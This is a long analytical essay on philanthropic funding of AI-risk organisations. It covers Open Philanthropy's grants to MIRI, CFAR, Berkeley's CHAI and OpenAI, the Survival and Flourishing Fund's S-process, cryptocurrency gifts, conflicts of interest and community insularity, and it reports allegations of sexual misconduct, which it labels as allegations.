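Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but in October 2017, after fourteen months, it committed $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was one very positive review of "logical induction", a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. This was the fifth of the results from 2016, the one no outsider had reviewed at the time because MIRI had not yet written it up.

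Open Philanthropy did not name the new reviewer, who was interested in AI safety and had a very high reputation in machine learning. At least one of its close advisers rated the reviewer outstanding. It had never found anyone else with these qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

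Putting so much weight on one opinion fits what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. If a good review raises the chance of an enormous success from 1% to 5%, the grant is worth five times as much, although it will still probably achieve nothing. But nobody could measure those percentages. A funder that asks enough experts will eventually find one who supports the grant, almost whatever it is for. An expert already interested in AI safety is more likely to be sympathetic, but one with no interest in it would have been a poor judge of whether the research was relevant.

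The second reason Open Philanthropy gave was that it had made several more grants for AI work since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy changed how it chose the amount for the next two grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. The members read and discussed material from each organisation, then each divided a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later. Each organisation's grant was the average of these "votes".

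Suppose three members have $10 million to divide between two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | $6 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Second member | $3 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Third member | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Average (the result) | $3 million | $4 million | $3 million |

Group A gets $3 million even though one member would have given it nothing. If the second member had also given it nothing, the group would still get $2 million because of the first member's vote, while under majority voting it would get nothing. Open Philanthropy chose averaging because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate. The first member could raise Group A's grant from $3 million to $4 million by voting for $9 million instead of $6 million.

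The committee set the size of MIRI's February 2019 grant, which came to $2,652,500 over two years after an addition that November (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). A year later it set another at $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. The other new grants MIRI received that spring were for $300,000 and $100,000. About $1.46 million of the large grant was originally to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and other funders covered his share.

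Open Philanthropy's explanations got shorter as its grants grew. It defended its $500,000 grant in 2016 with a long essay, but published only a few sentences about a later grant of $7.7 million. It wrote that the pros and cons were much the same as before and that the committee had set the amount. The explanation was short partly because the committee averaged its members' votes. Members who vote for different amounts may have different reasons, so nobody can really explain why the average was $7.7 million and not $5 million. Open Philanthropy could still have published each member's vote and reasons.

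In its 2018 strategy update, MIRI said it would keep most of its new research private by default because it feared that some results might help people build dangerous AI. Outsiders could therefore no longer review its newest work as they had in 2016. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported slow progress in the research its leaders had been most excited about.

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it was not giving these organisations as much vetting and oversight as it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they did. A small donor who sees a large grant from a professional funder may reasonably assume that somebody has vetted the recipient. Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI came to $14.6 million from 2016 to 2020, but it had examined the research in depth only for the first $500,000. The committee continued until February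 2022.

### Grants to CFAR

In July 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR, MIRI's spin-off, $1,035,000 over two years, although it thought CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected. Much of the money was meant to fix this by paying for better salaries, an operations manager and outside accountants. CFAR had few reserves after a poor fundraising drive, and other donors were unlikely to pay for such things on that scale.

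Open Philanthropy was interested in CFAR's workshops mainly because they brought talented people into effective altruism and work on AI risk. It believed the workshops had played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, and a CFAR summer programme had found new researchers for MIRI. When Open Philanthropy approved the CFAR grant, it guessed that finding researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. It substantially lowered that estimate after finishing its review of MIRI.

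The terms of the grant were more concrete than anything Open Philanthropy asked of MIRI. CFAR had to publish figures on how many of its alumni had changed careers, improve its accounts and report to supporters every quarter. By January 2018 it had largely met its operational targets, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy said it would judge this grant mainly on evidence that the workshops improved people's careers. In February 2020 it gave CFAR a last $375,000, enough for about a year, which it called an "exit grant", but it gave no reason on the grant page. The simplest guess is that the evidence on careers did not convince it, though it may also have found other programmes that recruited people more cheaply.

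Open Philanthropy separately paid for summer camps that CFAR helped to run for mathematically gifted teenagers. It lists $560,000 for the American camp in 2018 and $340,000 for a European one.

### Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley

In the same month as the first MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The centre planned to study, among other things, how a machine could infer people's values from their behaviour.

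Open Philanthropy relied on Russell's standing and on its belief that he cared more about the risks than any other mainstream academic of his seniority. It did not describe any review of his papers like its review of MIRI. It expected a centre at a major university to make AI safety a respectable subject, so that students could build careers in it. Its research on the history of philanthropy suggested that successful funders of new fields had very often started academic centres.

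Russell had other funding, including $280,000 from the American military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of it was already committed, and he would not have announced a centre on this scale without a new funder. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the foundation's decision, partly because long-term funding would help him recruit.

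It also recorded a forecast, giving a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its relevant technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Forecasts like this let a funder check its own judgement later, which was hard to do with a claim that MIRI's research might one day prove extremely valuable. But the centre could have met both conditions without making AI any safer.

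Open Philanthropy later gave the centre $200,000 for students and young researchers, and in January 2021 it renewed the main grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the renewal as $11,955,246 over five years, a figure updated in 2024. Open Philanthropy says it also spent $17,000 on publicity for Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

MIRI received less in total than the academic centre, $14.6 million against $17.7 million, but more per year, roughly $2.7 million against $1.8 million, because its money covers about five and a half years and the centre's about ten. Open Philanthropy was giving more each year to the group whose research it openly doubted. It had found MIRI closely aligned with its own values, and it described the committee's members as "close-in people". Someone who shares a group's view of the problem may understand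 its work better than an outsider would, but may also judge it less strictly.

Open Philanthropy could not easily have found more independent judges, because so few people understood the subject. Two of the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, Christiano and Steinhardt, were among the winners announced in 2015 of a Future of Life Institute competition that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund.

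## Jaan Tallinn's grant process and the cryptocurrency gifts, 2017 to 2022

Jaan Tallinn was the main alternative in these years for AI-risk organisations that Open Philanthropy turned down. He had been giving to the field since before Open Philanthropy existed. From 2017 he gave much more and increasingly let other people choose the recipients.

Tallinn first worked through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch set up in early 2017 to give researchers administrative and technical help. Because BERI was independent of universities, it could act faster than their administrations and serve several research groups at once. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), Critch asked for $50,000 for BERI, and the fund, which makes grants to projects on existential risk, gave him $14,838.

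BERI soon began making grants as well. Its first two, in September 2017, were $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. That December Tallinn gave about $5 million for the programme. A month later BERI gave CFAR $800,000 to help it buy a permanent venue, and then another $100,000 for a new version of LessWrong. Tallinn or Critch knew all of these groups well. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Critch had co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI.

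BERI later decided to move Tallinn's grantmaking to a separate body, and Critch oversaw the change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn's donations to BERI. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, has people assess them and recommends grants, which the donors then pay through other institutions. BERI went back to supporting researchers, and by July 2022 it had received over $7 million from Tallinn and over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the reference article *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

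A copy of SFF's home page kept by Longterm Wiki gives its totals as $2 million in 2019, $5 million in 2020, $20 million in 2021 and $16 million in 2022. They then rose to between $33 million and $41 million a year. Tallinn supplied most of the money, with smaller sums from Jed McCaleb and others. In 2026 the main round alone came to $63.64 million. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder that year, which made SFF less of an alternative to Moskovitz's money.

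The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists grants of $9.6 million to 17 recipients, $8.9 million of it from Tallinn. The largest were these:

| Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1,417,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $979,000 |
| Alpenglow, a policy group | $885,000 |
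| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | $880,000 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $591,000 |

Some smaller grants had little to do with AI. The European Biostasis Foundation, for example, received $103,000 for work on preserving people's bodies after death in the hope of reviving them.

### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) decides its grants with the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation". *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* credits the process to Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone. In a typical round, the funders agree on six advisers, called "recommenders", who read the applications, look into some of them and discuss them over several meetings.

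Each adviser estimates how much good every further dollar would do at each applicant. In the 2021 version this took three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. By default the curve was a straight line:

value of the next dollar = value of the first dollar × (1 − money received so far ÷ amount after which more is useless)

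If an adviser values the first dollar to an applicant at 10 and thinks more than $200,000 would be useless, she values the next dollar at 5 once the applicant has $100,000. Doubling all her numbers changes nothing, because the program uses them only to compare her own options. One of those options was to save money for a later round.

The funders then draw the same kind of curve for each adviser, showing how much they value letting that person direct another dollar. The program allocates the money $1,000 at a time until none is left. Each $1,000 from a funder goes to the adviser that funder values most at that point, then to the applicant where that adviser thinks it would do the most good. All the curves fall as money is allocated, so the next $1,000 may go elsewhere. In the second round of 2021, the adviser with the most money directed about twice as much as the adviser with the least.

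Suppose a funder has $300,000, and the curves work out so that the first of two advisers directs $200,000 and the second $100,000. Three groups have applied:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser's value for the first dollar | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Second adviser's value for the first dollar | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| More money is useless after | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Final grant | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

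The first adviser's money goes to Group A until the group has $100,000. Another dollar there is then worth 5, the same as the first dollar for Group B, so the program splits the remaining $100,000 equally between the two groups. The second adviser's money all goes to Group C, where even the last dollar is worth 5, more than she thinks any dollar would be worth at Group A or B.

Group C gets $100,000 although only one of the two advisers supports it, and under majority rule it would have got nothing. With six advisers, one could still make a grant from her own share if the other five opposed it. A lone supporter could also secure some money under Open Philanthropy's averaged votes, but this is the main principle of the S-process. SFF says the system generally favours whatever at least one adviser is excited about, so the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

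This method suits a field where nobody knows which research will matter. A vote tends to favour applicants that nobody dislikes, but most competent people may think an unusual idea is a waste of money. MIRI's research, for example, had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers. The method also requires advisers to say how much money a group could use, not only whether they like it. It has spread beyond SFF, and Lightcone Commons, a newer funding programme, adopted it in 2026.

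### What the process rewards

With curves, groups that ask for more tend to get more, even if they are no better. Suppose an adviser values the first dollar to each of two groups at 10. One group says honestly that it could use $100,000, and the other makes a plausible case for $1 million. If the adviser's money runs out when the next dollar to either group is worth 5, the first group gets $50,000 and the second gets $500,000, although the adviser may have wanted to fund the first in full. Advisers could adjust their curves to correct this, but one who took part in the second round of 2021 thought they had not come close to correcting it fully.

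The process also gives advisers a reason to understate how much they like an applicant. When two of them like the same one, whoever ranks it higher tends to pay for it, and the other has more left for her own favourites. The advisers in that round apparently tried hard not to game the process, and anyone who did risked losing influence over the money or not being invited back. The process relies on goodwill, which may be easier to keep up among six people than in a large programme.

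A more serious problem is that an adviser who gives a project a zero can't stop the others from recommending it. Her zero has the same effect whether she thinks the project is useless or dangerous, and for work on AI that difference matters a great deal. Philosophers call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic of them, who may be wrong. If each of six advisers independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

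The advisers could still try to persuade each other, and they dropped some grants after hearing objections. At first, any adviser could also keep a grant off the public list, though the applicant would still be paid. They unanimously gave up this power in 2021 because not using it would have looked like endorsing the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later found a better method, which was to publish the grant and mark it as disputed. This warns other donors but doesn't stop the payment. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that two advisers publicly disowned a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute.

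### The advisers and the applicants

Most of the advisers SFF has named for these early rounds came from the circles that were applying for the money, and Habryka had the most overlapping roles. He helped design the S-process, and SFF named him as an adviser in three consecutive rounds, in *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2020), *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021) and the next round's list of grants. In the third of these rounds, Lightcone received $880,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund $1,417,000, together nearly a quarter of the total. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) shows that Habryka was on the Long-Term Future Fund's team and also records $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF.

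SFF advisers declared their conflicts of interest at the start, and the group voted on them. An adviser with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or direct money to it. Habryka therefore should not have been able to fund either organisation himself, and the sums are not proof that anyone did him a favour. This rule can also hurt an applicant, because the adviser who has to stand aside may be the one who knows it best and supports it most. Another adviser had to stand aside on Lightcone and believed it got less money as a result. The rule doesn't address a shared outlook, so five advisers who think alike can fund each other's organisations without breaking it.

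About half of the $9.6 million went to charities with "effective altruism" in their names, although some of these were only fiscal sponsors for other groups. Part of the reason was that the advisers had other jobs and little time. They gave some groups hundreds of thousands of dollars or more after very little investigation. Applicants they already knew had a large advantage, because checking a stranger would have taken too long.

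SFF has since tried to bring in other views by changing its advisers each year and adding separate panels. In 2024 it had twelve advisers, six on the main panel and three each on panels for "freedom" and "fairness". The fairness panel recommended $326,000 for a laboratory at Brown University that got nothing from the other two panels. SFF also added a simulated adviser that used the average of everyone's curves, which moved the process slightly towards consensus. The simulated adviser accounted for $1.69 million of the $19 million recommended.

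The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) warned applicants that they might need several sittings to collect the information. Successful applicants in that round received about $565,000 on average. Under SFF's rules as of March 2026, a round takes six to eight months and only funded applicants receive feedback (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). SFF also doesn't generally track what grantees do afterwards, which makes it hard for new advisers to learn from past mistakes.

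To distribute money faster, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started "speculation grants", a form of regranting outside the main rounds. In January 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute, and he invited charities to apply (Aaronson 2022). These grants later became the usual way into the main round. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the people who award the grants, so an outsider now usually has to persuade one of them before the main panel will consider an application.

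### Gifts in cryptocurrency

In the second round of 2021, the advisers had almost more money than they could use. Each of them, deciding alone, would have returned a substantial part of the budget, and together they spent nearly all of it only because they wanted to fund different things. Much of the money came from cryptocurrency, whose prices had risen enormously. McCaleb had made his fortune in it, and the founders of the exchange FTX were about to start giving on a much larger scale.

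*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* set out a commitment for each year from 2020 to 2024, tied to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. For 2021, Tallinn committed to give 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, which was $718.11, or about $14.4 million in total. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports $22 million in grants, counting only money that reached its final recipients. Using the lowest price was cautious, since the same formula would have given $83 million at the mid-May 2021 price of about $4,170.

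MIRI's supporters included several people who had bought cryptocurrency early. In 2017 an anonymous investor gave it about $1 million in ether, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave more than $750,000 that December. MIRI announced much larger gifts in May 2021. The anonymous investor had given tokens from MakerDAO, a lending system built on Ethereum, and MIRI sold them for about $15.6 million. Buterin had given 1,050 ether, worth about $4.4 million. The investor thus overtook Open Philanthropy as MIRI's largest donor.

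These gifts made MIRI less dependent on a grantmaker that had openly doubted its research. The donor of the MakerDAO tokens let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million a year until 2024, with the rest available in 2025, so the money also gave it a few years of security. MIRI sold the tokens after receiving them, so the fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 did not reduce the gift's value.

### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

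Buterin's largest gift to AI-risk work came from cryptocurrency he hadn't asked for. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent half of all its tokens to his public address as a publicity stunt. The price then soared, and his tokens were worth billions of dollars on paper. In 2021 he destroyed most of them and gave away the rest, including a large block to the Future of Life Institute. People usually value the gift to the institute at $665 million, more than sixty times what Elon Musk had promised it in 2015.

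The paper value of a gift of tokens is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which may come from a sale of only a few thousand dollars' worth. Many such tokens trade through automated pools. A pool holds two currencies, and in the simplest design it sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays the same. Suppose a pool holds $10 million in ether and tokens worth $10 million at the current price. A charity that sells the pool tokens with a paper value of $1 million receives about $909,000. If it instead sells $100 million worth at once, it receives only about $9.1 million, because the pool holds only $10 million in ether.

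Selling slowly, or through several exchanges and private buyers, brings in much more than selling all at once, because new buyers have time to arrive. But it also exposes the seller to changes in the price. Shiba Inu fell sharply when news of Buterin's gifts spread in May 2021, since traders expected the charities to sell. By late October it had risen well above its May peak, and in 2022 it lost most of that value. The institute's tokens could therefore have brought in a small fraction of $665 million or considerably more, depending on when and how it sold them.

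Even a fraction of Buterin's gift would have changed the institute's position. Buterin could not take back the tokens he had given, whereas Musk had been able to stop paying OpenAI. The institute no longer had to persuade Open Philanthropy or any other funder that its plans were sensible, and it could offend AI companies without risking its income. It set up fellowships in Buterin's name and became a grantmaker. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

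A charity with this much money also has little need to listen to critics. Small donors could no longer put much pressure on the institute by withdrawing their support, and no large funder was in a position to examine its work as Open Philanthropy had examined MIRI's. A small board that included Max Tegmark and Tallinn made the decisions about one of the largest gifts the field had ever received.

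## Personal ties between funders, grantees and AI companies

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser defended the Singularity Institute against criticism from Holden Karnofsky. In May 2015, he announced on MIRI's blog that he was leaving to work for Karnofsky in a research post at GiveWell. He then moved to Open Philanthropy and came to lead its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. He was also a director of the AI company Anthropic until May 2024, when the company announced that he was stepping down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy.

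Nick Beckstead handled grants on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, and in 2017 he also managed the Long-Term Future Fund. In February 2022 the Future Fund, the grantmaking programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its launch with Beckstead as its head. Two of his colleagues there later worked at AI companies, Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and Avital Balwit at Anthropic, according to their own essays.

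Fortune reported in February 2025 that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and started it in 2021 with her brother Dario and other former OpenAI staff. While Karnofsky was still at Open Philanthropy, he disclosed in his essays that she held shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

People also move from funders to the groups that test AI systems. Ajeya Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, according to an interview by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists. She has since joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, according to Robert Wiblin's notes on the interview. Staff of several AI-risk organisations also shared an office in Berkeley, which Lightcone, the group behind LessWrong, ran until March 2023.

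These ties are unsurprising in a field that employed so few people. In 2015, MIRI was one of the few places where a funder could find someone to hire who knew the arguments about AI risk. But the ties could still distort funding. A grantmaker might ask less of a friend than of a stranger, or rely on advisers who work for the applicant. People who know of a problem might also keep quiet because the person they would be complaining about is close to their funder.

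### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was then still a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the grant was $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, work on future policy problems and good basic research.

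Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was sixty times the size of its first grant to MIRI seven months earlier. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the grant and a partnership. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, although it thought the money would probably do some good as well, so it was paying mostly for influence and information.

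The grant page ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its head. Karnofsky was also engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei. He took the board seat that came with the grant.

Open Philanthropy had professional reasons for funding OpenAI. It wanted to get close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought such organisations would be essential for making safety research respectable and for shaping policy if powerful AI came soon. In its view, only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, and Google already owned DeepMind. Of the two, only OpenAI was a nonprofit looking for donations, so a funder with no friends there could have reached the same conclusion.

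Open Philanthropy based its view of which organisations qualified "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought. It did not name those advisers, or say whether Amodei and Christiano, two of the four people who had advised it on MIRI's research the year before, had stood aside. It also counted the existing personal relationships as an advantage, because they would help the two organisations communicate. This was probably true, but readers might also see those relationships as a reason for caution about the grant.

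Open Philanthropy also had to explain why it was giving OpenAI so much more than it gave groups that worked only on risk. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than those groups would. It considered plans for more than ten years ahead very unreliable, and thought a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in many possible futures, while a particular line of research might help in only one. OpenAI also had other donors, so it would depend on Open Philanthropy less than some smaller groups did.

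A rough calculation shows why the grant could seem good value. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Suppose that OpenAI then had a 20% chance of being decisive, and that a friendly director had a 1% chance of turning a disaster into a success. Multiplying the three gives at least one chance in 5,000 of preventing a catastrophe that might kill billions of people, for $30 million. But the money and the endorsement could also help OpenAI to build dangerous systems sooner. If that turned a success into a disaster in 2% of the cases where OpenAI was decisive, the grant would do more harm than good. Nobody in 2017 could estimate these chances precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the decision rested on the judgement of people who knew OpenAI well, several of whom were close to its staff.

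Within weeks, the writer Ben Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI did not need the money, so it must be getting something else out of the deal. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI's claim to be a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which is consistent with the roughly $7.5 million Open Philanthropy had given to the cause by October 2016.

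Hoffman was probably wrong that the money hardly mattered. The $30 million was only 3% of the sum OpenAI's founders had announced, but it was about 22% of the donations OpenAI received, and it came in the year Musk withheld his own gifts. The grant therefore gave Open Philanthropy a better claim to influence than Hoffman thought. Its importance also strengthens the later criticism that it helped a company which went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. Without the grant, OpenAI might have found other donors or turned itself into a business sooner, but that would have taken time.

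People inside the field have made this criticism too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with safety researchers conducted from March 2023 to February 2024. The mistakes that some of them named include supporting the leading AI companies and doing too little independent thinking. The interviewees were not a representative sample, so the interviews don't show how common either view was.

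It is harder to say what the board seat achieved, because board discussions are private and a director who persuades colleagues to drop a bad idea leaves little trace. Open Philanthropy had planned to review informally each year whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI, and to do so more thoroughly if it considered a renewal. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife and her colleagues started Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors, a majority of the board, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but they could not make the decision hold. Within a week he was back and she was leaving the board.

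These relationships meant that Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI, on which the rest of its case depended, was not independent, though they do not prove that friendship decided the grant. An outside reviewer with no ties to either side would have cost little compared with the $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews before its much smaller first grant to MIRI. For OpenAI, it said it had visited the office, talked with the leadership and other organisations, and consulted its technical advisers.

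### Rules on conflicts of interest

Five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also removed most of the old ones from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the grant. It cited its changing view of what was important to publish and the privacy of its staff and grantees.

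The privacy concern is reasonable. A complete list of disclosures would let strangers see who was living together, who was dating and when either had ended. Many people would rather not apply for a grant if it meant making those details public.

Staff who investigate grants must still disclose relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve the grants take them into account. Open Philanthropy doesn't rule out grants where a personal connection exists, because it believes that doing so would mean missing some of its best opportunities. Internal disclosure works well when a junior employee recommends a friend's project, since a senior colleague can discount the recommendation or ask someone else to check it, but less well when the person with the tie runs the organisation. Karnofsky's staff presumably knew where he lived, but it is awkward for a subordinate to say that the boss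 is too close to an applicant.

The Long-Term Future Fund has used a simpler rule. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one manager described a shared spreadsheet in which anyone could note their own or a colleague's conflict. The other managers then decided whether the person with the conflict should withdraw from voting. The manager called this procedure relatively informal and hoped to have a more formal policy by the next round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a similar rule.

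Conflict-of-interest rules stop people from voting money to their own employers or partners. They are less useful when the colleagues who judge the conflict belong to the same circle, because a friendship that would stand out to an outsider may seem ordinary to them. When disclosures are private, outsiders, including donors, cannot check how often ties occur. A funder could protect privacy and still publish how many grants involved a declared relationship, what share of its money went to those grants, and how often the person concerned stood aside.

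### How the community trains its own judges

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examines a different kind of tie, formed through shared reading, training and beliefs. It studies how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going, and treats it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

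Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues began their research in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, was giving away large sums. Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they first looked at his Future Fund to see who worked on AI risk. They then studied four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

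They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, and that its ways of recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Ahmed said that many recruits had studied computer science, mathematics, philosophy or physics, and often read the same few books. Much of the community's research appeared on forums without peer review, and other members quickly built on it.

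Money helps to bring in outsiders. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Crooked Timber, 2023), an earlier summary of this research, describes competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million, which organisers increasingly attached to academic computer science conferences. Ahmed told Hendrix in an interview (*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024) that some professors used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of teaching for a term, and saw it as just another grant without looking into the beliefs behind it.

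This matters for grants because an assessor and an applicant who have never met may have read the same books, taken the same career advice and learned to admire the same researchers. Neither has a conflict of interest to declare, but the applicant will find it easy to sound sensible to the assessor. An applicant who thinks about AI differently has to challenge assumptions that the assessor has never questioned.

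The study has clear limits as evidence about funding. It started from one funder's programme, so it was likely to find people with something in common. Ahmed and colleagues described this community in depth but did not examine others. Most academic fields have favourite books, prizes and career networks, so without a comparison we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed. The researchers also did not test whether particular grants went to worse projects because of these ties.

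The paper is also limited by how it was reviewed. It appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on power in AI, and the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. The editors wanted to publish work that had struggled to get published, and said that earlier reviewers had often complained that such papers were too negative or generalised too much. Reviewers who share a paper's outlook may miss its weaknesses, and the paper describes much the same problem in AI safety.

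Ahmed later said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the belief that advanced AI could solve all social problems receives far more money than work on the everyday harms of AI. She gave no figures, and her comparison would combine spending by AI companies with gifts to charities that want to restrain those companies. She also told Hendrix that people on the community's forums had sometimes suggested not mentioning a project's links to effective altruism. Her colleagues had seen such posts, but she did not say how many.

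*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes researchers who built their own institutions outside academia. This freed them from academia's drawbacks, but they may also have lost some of its strengths. Readers disputed how insular the field is, and one commented that researchers who cannot fund their own work have to fit their ideas to whatever will appeal to a funder. That would be true in a university too, but a rejected applicant there can often try several funders whose staff don't know each other.

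In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an outside audit or independent replication of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. But if outside checks are even fairly rare, a funder has little to rely on except the opinions of people it trusts, so personal ties matter more.

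### The 2023 reports of sexual misconduct

On 3 February 2023, TIME magazine published an investigation into sexual misconduct in effective altruism. Seven women connected to the movement told TIME they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, and they partly blamed the movement. One of them, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, had written on an effective altruist forum three months earlier that men controlled most of the access to funding and opportunities. Some replies were hostile, and one commenter thought her post was bad for work on the problem. In another passage, quoted in *EA sexual harassment and abuse*, she said that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to draw her into groups with several sexual partners, and had shamed or pressured her when she refused.

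A month later Bloomberg published a second investigation, *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (Huet, 2023), which also covered the rationalist community. It described people who shared beliefs, money and homes. In a passage quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, one woman said she had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, and that when she asked about them, her peers dismissed them as minor flaws next to the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later alleged that an AI researcher she was dating had committed sexual misconduct against her, and filed a report with the San Francisco police.

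These are allegations. The seven accounts are serious, but they don't show how common misconduct was, and neither investigation shows whether it was more common here than in other communities of young people in technology. Some members objected that several of the incidents TIME reported had happened in the wider social scene in the San Francisco Bay Area and had little to do with effective altruist organisations.

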